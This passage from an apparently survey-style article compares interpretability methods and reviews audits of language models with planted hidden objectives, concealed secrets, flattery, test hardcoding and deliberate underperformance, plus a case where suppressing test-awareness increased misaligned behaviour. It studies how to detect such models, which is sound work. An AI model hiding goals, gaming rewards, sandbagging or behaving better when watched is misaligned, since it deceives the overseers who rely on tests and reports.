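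There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers chose J-space directions for their effect on what the model says, so it isn't surprising that these directions control verbal reports better than others do. The effect on multi-step reasoning is better evidence because it is less predictable. The researchers also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments found.

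### Invention and inference

All these tools can return a statement that the target model never represented. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts and report it as the model's belief. Suppose the user mentioned growing up in Galway, and the oracle answers a question about nationality with "Irish". Three experiments could help show where that answer came from. The table gives the expected results in clear cases.

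| Source of "Irish" | Ask again with an activation from an unrelated text | Train a linear probe for "Irish" | Swap "Irish" for "French" in the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle guessed from the question | Still "Irish" | Finds nothing | No effect |
| The oracle inferred it from "Galway" | A different answer | Finds little | No effect |
| The target model had concluded it | A different answer | Finds it | Changes its later answers about the user |

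SelfIE's relevancy score, like the first experiment, compares the text with and without the activation. It can detect when the model guessed the text without using the activation, but not when the model used the activation to infer something that the activation doesn't itself encode.

A linear probe is useful for the second because it can do much less reasoning than a language model. On the questions about facts such as Plato, Pepper and colleagues found that linear probes identified the missing fact in 85.6% of cases, compared with 91.0% for the adapter. So most of these facts were in the activations in a fairly simple form, and the model didn't need to work them out while describing the activation. But a probe can learn that "Galway" goes with "Irish", so its training data needs to include texts from Irish users who give no such clue.

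The swap, used in the spider experiment, is the most informative of the three. But it can fail even when the reading is correct, for example because the direction is inaccurate or the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also compare a reading with the results of a different method. In one case, they rigged a code execution tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool replied. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active by then.

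The translating model's prior knowledge also matters. In the secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on the original model, before anyone had taught a copy of it the secret. The oracle's own weights didn't contain the word, so it had to get it from the activations or guess it from hints in them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a model with a hidden objective, they built the NLA from that same model, as they would in a real audit, so its weights already contained the knowledge it was supposed to uncover. Some of its descriptions named a fictitious study that the target model had learned about in training. The verbalizer may have produced the study's name from its own weights in response to a related activation, even if the target model wasn't representing the study at that moment.

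## Theoretical limits of each approach

Better tools could fix many of the problems in these experiments. But some critics argue that one or another of these approaches depends on a false assumption and would fail even with better tools.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of representation engineering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If methods such as steering vectors look only for directions, and networks represent some important concepts in other ways, these methods will miss or distort those concepts.

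*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Work by Park and others from 2024 makes three more precise claims about a single yes-or-no concept. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations for two inputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

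- Subspace: $h' - h = \alpha v$, with the same direction $v$ for every such pair and a positive number $\alpha$ that can vary.
- Measurement: a linear probe predicts the concept.
- Intervention: adding a multiple of $v$ changes the concept.

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the formal definition also requires selectivity, which means that adding $v$ must not change the probability of an unrelated concept $z$:

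$$\Pr(z \mid h + \alpha v) = \Pr(z \mid h).$$

Park and colleagues proved that the three claims agree if one measures angles between vectors in a suitable way. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, where the network computes its scores from dot products. Researchers usually read and steer the middle layers, where they have to rely on experiments.

Many experiments support the weak form. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and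 no single direction captures that combination.

Other experiments refute the strong form. Language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and numbers in spirals. Suppose a model represents the four seasons as spring (1,0), summer (0,1), autumn (−1,0) and winter (0,−1). The step from spring to summer is (−1,1). Adding the same step to autumn gives (−2,1), which is closer to autumn than to any other season. Adding a fixed vector can't move every season to the next one, because the correct operation is a quarter turn.

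Linear methods still partly work here. A probe along (0,1) detects summer, and a researcher can swap spring for summer by subtracting spring's vector and adding summer's. But projecting out a single direction wouldn't remove the concept. Removing the first entry, for example, makes spring and autumn identical but leaves summer and winter distinct.

If a model did not represent deception as a single direction, a lie detector might work on some kinds of lie and miss others, and removing the direction would leave part of the concept in place. Bartoszcze and colleagues acknowledge that representation engineering is built on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. Researchers could use nonlinear probes instead, but these can compute things that the model itself never computed. In a model trained on a board game, for example, a probe could work out a stone's colour from whether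 it belongs to the current player and which colour is to move.

The argument therefore refutes any claim that linear methods can find everything, but it doesn't undermine a direction that has passed its own tests. Each success covers only one concept in one model, at certain layers and on certain data. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of two models that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. This is a concern for anyone who wants to monitor rare behaviours.

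### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In principle, mechanistic interpretability doesn't require concepts to be linear, though sparse autoencoders assume it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four properties of its explanations:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network alone, not a larger system with tools or a written chain of thought.
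- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain of causes, without unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

By this definition, a successful probe isn't a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't identify causes. An attribution graph comes closer, but its error nodes and fixed attention patterns leave parts of the causal chain unexplained. The definition is also restricted to the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that explaining a network may not explain a system that runs it many times or combines several networks.

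They also require the steps of an explanation to match the network's own intermediate steps. The schoolbook method of addition gives the same sums as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it fails this requirement if the attribution graph is right. Since researchers can't look up the true steps, they can only test for a match.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

If incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show that any one of the explanations is right. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

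In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same.

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, researcher sets A to 1 | X = 0, researcher sets B to 1 |
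|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the ordinary test in the first two columns. Preferring small circuits makes things worse, because it rules out the only complete one and gives no reason to choose between the other two. Only the complete circuit passes the stricter test in the last two columns. If an engineer trusts the circuit with A only and disables A to stop a harmful output, the output will continue. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small caused a similar surprise.

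Larger networks allow far more alternative explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, even under tests that swapped internal values.

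These counts are partly due to a strict standard, which treats the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues also warn that toy networks may not be representative. In their experiments, the number of explanations rose with the size of the network and fell when they trained it on several tasks at once. Language models are larger and are trained on more tasks. In a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

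Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for a similar problem in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. He ran automatic circuit discovery with thousands of combinations of settings from published work and turned each circuit into a short standard statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

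Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, lower than for random circuits. The circuits' behaviour was also almost uncorrelated, so many of them may have been poor approximations. The study is therefore better evidence that current discovery methods are unreliable than that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations.

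One reply is to use stricter tests. If some candidate explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only rule out wrong ones, as the example with A and B shows. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

A pragmatist would instead say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it supports accurate predictions and control. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. This reply works when two explanations make the same predictions about everything a user needs to know. The circuits for A and B make the same predictions for every ordinary input but different ones for what happens after a repair, so an engineer can't treat them as interchangeable.

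Probes have a similar problem. In one experiment in "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability", linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than guessing would, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of copies of BERT with random weights. As with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, the probes' success therefore didn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

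### Whether a huge model has a short explanation

Even a unique explanation might be too long for anyone to understand. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025):

1. People can grasp only a short explanation, of perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte.
2. The abilities of an advanced model depend on terabytes of weights.
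3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same thing.
4. Such an explanation is therefore unlikely to exist.

Hendrycks and his co-author add that a shorter description loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record, including a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model that took months to find the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather patterns without tracing every molecule. Their preferred example is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to introduce.

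The argument is strong against a complete explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of how the model works. One sentence can explain how to look up a name in a telephone directory with a million entries, although a reader still needs the entries to find a number. Much of a language model may likewise consist of stored facts that the model retrieves in a few shared ways.

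Partial explanations can also be useful. For example, a person can understand the circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model without understanding the rest of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose: a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but a safety guarantee needs a much more precise one. The objection about unusual cases therefore still applies to guarantees.

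Another reply is that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. AI systems already label neurons and annotate attribution graphs, and they could search a very long explanation for the part that answers a particular question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, that people with enough time and good tools could understand everything important in such a model. They give no argument for it, and it would be false if models relied on important concepts that no human could understand. People who rely on AI systems for analysis would also have to trust their summaries, which could leave out the same unusual cases.

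A direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit, but detectors built on such directions have failed on something as simple as a pirate accent, so the argument from compression doesn't favour representation engineering either. Its top-down approach is easier mainly because it aims to explain less.

### Explanations from the same process as the answer

Self-explanations are short and easy to read, but there may be no reason to expect them to be true. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues as follows:

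1. When a model explains an answer, it runs the same process of predicting tokens again.
2. A true explanation of the process behind the answer has to draw on information about that process, such as the activations involved.
3. The model has no access to this information while it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect how the model produced the answer.

A system could use one process both to act and to report on its actions, so the fact that the same process produces a model's answer and its explanation proves little by itself. The argument against self-explanation depends on the claim that the model has no access to the computation behind its answer, which is too strong for transformers. The vectors at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so when a model continues the conversation, the activations from its answer are either still in memory or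 recomputed, and attention heads can read from them. But attention heads can't read the weights, and only the last layers can read what the last layers computed earlier, which leaves little processing to describe it.

Concept injection shows that models' reports about themselves sometimes depend on their internal states. It doesn't show that ordinary explanations do, and Haiku's account of how it does addition is evidence that some don't. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that genuine introspection is unlikely, which fits the evidence better than the claim that it never happens, although the experiments suggest that its likelihood depends on the model and the question.

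An explanation can also be accurate without introspection. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that counterfactuals from models with 2 to 8 billion weights could be highly faithful, though each one needed checking. Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as genuine explanations of a mechanism, although they can work entirely from inputs and outputs. By that standard, a checked counterfactual should count too, even though he might object that it describes behaviour and not the mechanism behind it.

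### Why training can favour plausibility

If a model can report some of its reasons, training could in principle make its reports more accurate. But developers often train models on people's ratings, and raters can't see the computation behind an explanation. They can therefore reward a faithful explanation only when it also looks better.

In the Rooney example, the faithful explanation would have been "I chose A because the earlier answers were all A." A rater might give this 3 out of 10, because it is a bad reason, and give the story about American football 7 out of 10. Training on these ratings would make the false explanation more likely, even if the model could give the true one. If the model also learns to agree with its users, it may give whatever reason they expect. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was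 wrong.

This problem comes from the reward, so developers could reduce it by rewarding explanations that help an observer predict the model's other answers, or that match the measured effect of removing a hint. Such rewards would favour faithfulness only as far as these tests measure it. An explanation that predicts well can still omit an important cause, as in the loan example.

### Different levels or rival claims

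The three approaches often describe the same system at different levels, roughly in Marr's sense, so their explanations can all be true. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations.

When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a representation engineer might find a direction for Texas, a circuits researcher might trace how "Dallas" activates it, and the model might explain that it first identified the state. These accounts are compatible, and each makes the others more credible. For addition, the model's explanation and the attribution graph are both meant to describe the steps of the calculation, but the steps differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

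Whether a circuit can contradict a claim about a direction depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that activations along a truth direction differ between true and false statements, hardly any circuit could contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more before calling activity a representation, including that the model uses the information to perform its task. The claim that a model uses its truth direction to choose answers is about mechanism, and a complete circuit in which no component reads that direction would refute it.

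## Comparisons on the same task

Explanations from different approaches can be compatible but not equally useful, and a developer with limited time has to choose a method. Results from separate studies can't settle that choice, because researchers used different tasks and units. The circuit for the Mary and John task kept 87% of the original logit difference, and self-explanations removed up to 36.5% of observers' errors, but these percentages can't be ranked against each other. The team that develops a method also usually chooses the task, the baselines and the settings.

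A fair comparison gives every method the same task and holds five other things equal:

- Data: every method learns from the same examples and faces the same test cases. Dropping the hard cases for one method raises its score.
- Labels: a method with labelled examples has an advantage over one without, as logistic regression probably had over LAT in Beaglehole and colleagues' test.
- Access: a method that reads activations should be at least as good as one that uses only text. Otherwise the extra access has gained nothing.
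- Computing cost: an SAE is expensive to train but covers thousands of concepts, while a probe is cheap and covers one. The better bargain depends on how many concepts the user needs.
- Skill: an expert can tune a steering strength or reword a prompt until it works. Even automated users differ. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave AI auditors different background material, such as earlier transcripts of the model under study, and found that this can change the results of an audit.

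### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) came close to this standard on data and labels. It compared about a dozen methods on two instruction-following Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, at two layers of each. The concepts, 500 for each layer, came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE features, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The supervised methods all learned from the same 144 examples per concept, half of which did not contain it. Generating the examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

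They tested each method on two tasks. The first was to detect the concept in about 72 new texts, scored by AUROC. Some texts were deliberately confusing and used a related word in another sense. For a concept about finance, for example, such a text might mention a river bank.

The second task was steering. The model answered ten ordinary requests per concept while the method pushed it towards the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. A judge, also a language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

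$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later used the same scoring. In one example, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. It received 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another, a model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. It received 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

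Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the requests to choose the best strength for each concept, and scored the method on the other half. The table gives averages over the layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning small edits to activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts) | – | 0.68 | – |
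| Fine-tuning low-rank adapters (LoRA) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled data | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was much larger in the 9B model. Among the methods that push along a direction, only ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues that trains one direction to both detect and steer, came close to it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, as in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment.

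The conclusion that SAEs weren't competitive is stronger for steering than for detection, because better feature selection improved detection but not steering. Most of the SAEs' deficit on detection came from choosing a feature by its automatic label. When the researchers used the 144 examples to choose the feature instead, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so a method could do well on this test without learning anything about the model's representations.

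Every concept came from the SAE's own list, which gave the SAEs an advantage because the dictionary was supposed to have an entry for each one. It may have no entry for a concept that a user chooses. But some labels are wrong, and this lowered the SAEs' scores. If a feature labelled "coffee" really represents beans, steering with it produces text about beans and scores zero, while a prompt can name coffee directly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

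Prompting also has an unavoidable advantage, because developers had already trained the models to follow instructions. This matters for a scientific comparison of directions, but a developer who wants a certain output can use that training without doing any more. Prompting in AxBench means telling a model what to do, so its success is not evidence that models explain themselves well.

### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

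Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. One Gemma feature is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", and amplifying it slightly had no effect. Amplifying a feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

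They tell the two kinds apart by amplifying a feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and checking whether the words the feature should promote become more likely. This takes one run per feature. After discarding features that did badly on this check, they scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reports for SAEs.

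Arad and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two to three times, but they scored 0.293 and 0.387 without discarding any features, so part of the improvement came from elsewhere in their setup. Discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test. The other methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts, including those for which the SAE had no useful feature, so the methods aren't compared on the same concepts.

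In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen went further in a paper subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE feature, they measured how much of a post activated it, then looked for a tag whose posts it picked out well. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also used sparser SAEs and different layers of the 9B model, and set the chosen feature to a fixed value, whereas AxBench had added a vector.

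On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. It scored below prompting, but only slightly when they counted only whether the concept appeared. Removing the check on a feature's effect and using less sparse SAEs each made a modest difference, so the improvement seems to come mainly from matching features to human tags. They also list choosing the strength separately for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report doing this too.

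The comparison with the baselines in the title is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on other concepts and at other layers. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because tags like "baseball" are simpler than Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA might have improved too, so the claim that SAEs match it needs a test in which both steer towards the same concepts. The method also failed on Llama-3.1-8B.

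The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. AxBench tests whether a feature with a given automatic label can steer a model towards that label, and usually it can't do this well. Jørgensen and Hansen test whether the features that best fit a human tag can steer towards it, and often they can. The AxBench result applies to a developer who needs one particular behaviour, while Jørgensen and Hansen's is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether SAE directions affect the output at all. Both studies rank prompting first, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" that is less useful in production.

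Choosing and tuning features also takes work that a single score does not measure. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best method, and including similar features that a concept has split into can help. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, note that each feature needs its own search for a good strength. They found that a feature's closeness to other directions in the dictionary partly predicts how hard it will be to steer, which could shorten the search.

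### Intervention success and coherence

AxBench uses one score for both an intervention's success and its damage to the rest of the answer. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and yoga. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama3.1-8B rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.71 to 0.94.

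Strengths aren't comparable across methods, since a strength of 5 may be a slight push for a probe and a violent one for an SAE. The researchers therefore measured how far each intervention moved the activation, relative to its original size:

$$\frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

An activation of length 10 that moves by 6 has an edit distance of 0.6, whichever method moved it.

They also adapted the logit lens to change activations, by raising the score of a word such as "yoga" and using an approximate inverse of the output matrix to find an activation that would produce the higher score. At the same edit distance, this method and the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation, usually succeeded more often than SAEs, probes and steering vectors. The exception was ReFT-r1 on Gemma. With coherence close to normal, the two lenses succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time.

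The test suits the lenses because success means producing a certain word, and they push directly towards that word. They had no such word to push towards when the goal was to make the model write in French. No internal method was consistently good at that goal or at two other complex ones, religious references and gendered language.

The probes separated their training and test sentences perfectly on every topic but steered poorly, probably because they had learned some accidental difference between the two sets. The SAE also failed in some cases. A feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented coffee beans, and steering towards yoga produced the sentence "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." Even when SAE edits and lens edits both worked, they were nearly perpendicular, so a direction that works isn't necessarily the model's only direction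 for the concept.

Prompting again gave the best combination of success and coherence. Bhalla and colleagues and the AxBench team independently reached similar conclusions, so the result is less likely to be due to one unusual choice of test.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Steering benchmarks compare how well people can control a model. In an audit, an investigator tries to discover something about the model, which is closer to explaining it. Researchers can score the investigator if they planted the answer themselves.

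In 2025, Anthropic asked human teams to find the hidden objective of a model that it had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how the model learned 52 invented errors, for instance that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong in them. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four results are far too few to compare questioning with internal tools. People also can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer, so later studies used language models as investigators instead.

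Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret in language models. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction that it wouldn't reveal. A third answered as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The auditors were language models with 4 or 8 billion weights, smaller than the models they audited. They were told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction.

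When the researchers questioned the models directly, the best methods were indirect prompts that made the model continue a disclosure instead of deciding whether to make one. These prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Logit lens and SAE readings also helped with those two, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker internal results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, which leaves little about it in the activations. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret, internal readings improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the auditor more chances to guess. Lists of words from the activations were more useful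 than descriptions of SAE features.

Karvonen and colleagues later applied activation oracles to the same three secrets. The oracles beat every earlier method on two of them, but indirect prompting still did better on the third, the encoded instruction.

AuditBench covers far more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour either with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it, then gave the model weaker or stronger training against confessing. This produced 56 models, four for each behaviour.

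The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. After a fixed amount of work, it gave ten predictions and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Indirect prompts that the agent writes | 34.5–35.0% |
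| Many indirect prompts that a helper model writes | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results of an existing automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

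Part of the gain from questioning came from a second language model, because the indirect prompts were useless until that model wrote them in bulk. The gain also largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On those models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

An extra tool can make an agent perform worse by giving it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. An agent can also fail to use a good clue. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents become more capable.

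In other cases the clue was enough for the agent to succeed. For a model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with two of the helper-written prompting tools.

A newer method combines questioning with access to the weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single low-rank adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the adapter raised the agent's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal tool. The paper's results for existing tools differ from those in AuditBench, so these figures are comparable only with one another.

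They also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from Anthropic's game. With the adapter, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. None of the answers disclosed the objective behind these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models.

### What planted behaviours may fail to represent

Planting a behaviour in a model gives researchers a known answer to check explanations against, but it can also make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave traces of that subject throughout the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues first trained their secret-word model without unrelated conversations, and internal tools performed unrealistically well. They then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. Two studies could therefore rank internal tools differently just because their planted models had different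 training data.

*Diff Mining* uses such traces by comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. For the model with 52 biases, the words it found included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", both subjects of planted errors. The result is impressive, but the method requires the earlier model, and a concern that arose gradually over months of training may not produce such a clear list.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also favour questioning. AuditBench's most successful prompts have the model continue plain text, and they worked in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. Those models had read thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour. A model that learned a bad habit from rewards may never have seen such a description, so it may have nothing similar to repeat.

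The scoring is also more forgiving than a real audit. The agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, but in a real audit, nine false alarms for each real one could waste most of an investigator's time. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, whereas nobody knows whether a new model has anything to find. These success rates therefore don't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a harmless model.

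Planted behaviours aren't always easy to detect, though. In a game at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten detection methods reliably identified them. With their adapter, 33.0% of responses for these models described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models that weren't underperforming deliberately. That difference is a useful warning sign, but it is too weak to establish that a particular model is underperforming on purpose.

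The comparisons in this section cover tools from the three approaches, under the conditions in the table. None includes attribution graphs or the reasons a model ordinarily gives for its answers.

| Study | Task | Access | Best method | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Detect a concept | Text for prompting, activations for most others | Difference-in-means, probes and ReFT-r1, with no clear winner | Counting words did almost as well |
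| Wu and colleagues | Steer towards a concept | Text for prompting, activations or weights for the others | Prompting | Concepts came from unreliable SAE labels |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steer towards a human tag | Text for prompting, activations for SAEs | Prompting, with SAEs near the old LoRA score | LoRA not tested on the new concepts |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Steer without losing coherence | Text for prompting, activations for the others | Prompting | Mostly simple topics, with success judged by single words |
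| Anthropic's auditing game | Find a hidden objective | Varied tools for human teams | No ranking, but three of four teams succeeded | Only four teams and one model |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Guess a planted secret | Text or activations | Indirect prompts for two of three secrets | Small auditors that knew what kind of secret to look for |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Find one of 14 planted behaviours | Text or activations | Indirect prompts from a helper model | Little gain on the hardest models |
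| Shenoy and colleagues | Find the same 14 behaviours | Weights | Trained self-reports | Needs many fine-tuned copies with known behaviours |

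## Use in assessments of deployed models

Unlike the AuditBench researchers, a developer preparing a release has no planted behaviour to check findings against. Developers describe their tests in system cards, long documents they publish with a model. Some cards now include evidence from the model's activations as well as from its behaviour and written reasoning.

### Unspoken recognition of tests

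A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users. Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, but this misses any suspicion it doesn't put into words.

During automated audits of the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers used steering to inhibit the model's internal representations associated with being tested. According to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other evaluations.

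Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also do this with real attempts, and the steering simply impaired its judgement. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active when real users attempt misuse, which would make the second explanation more likely.

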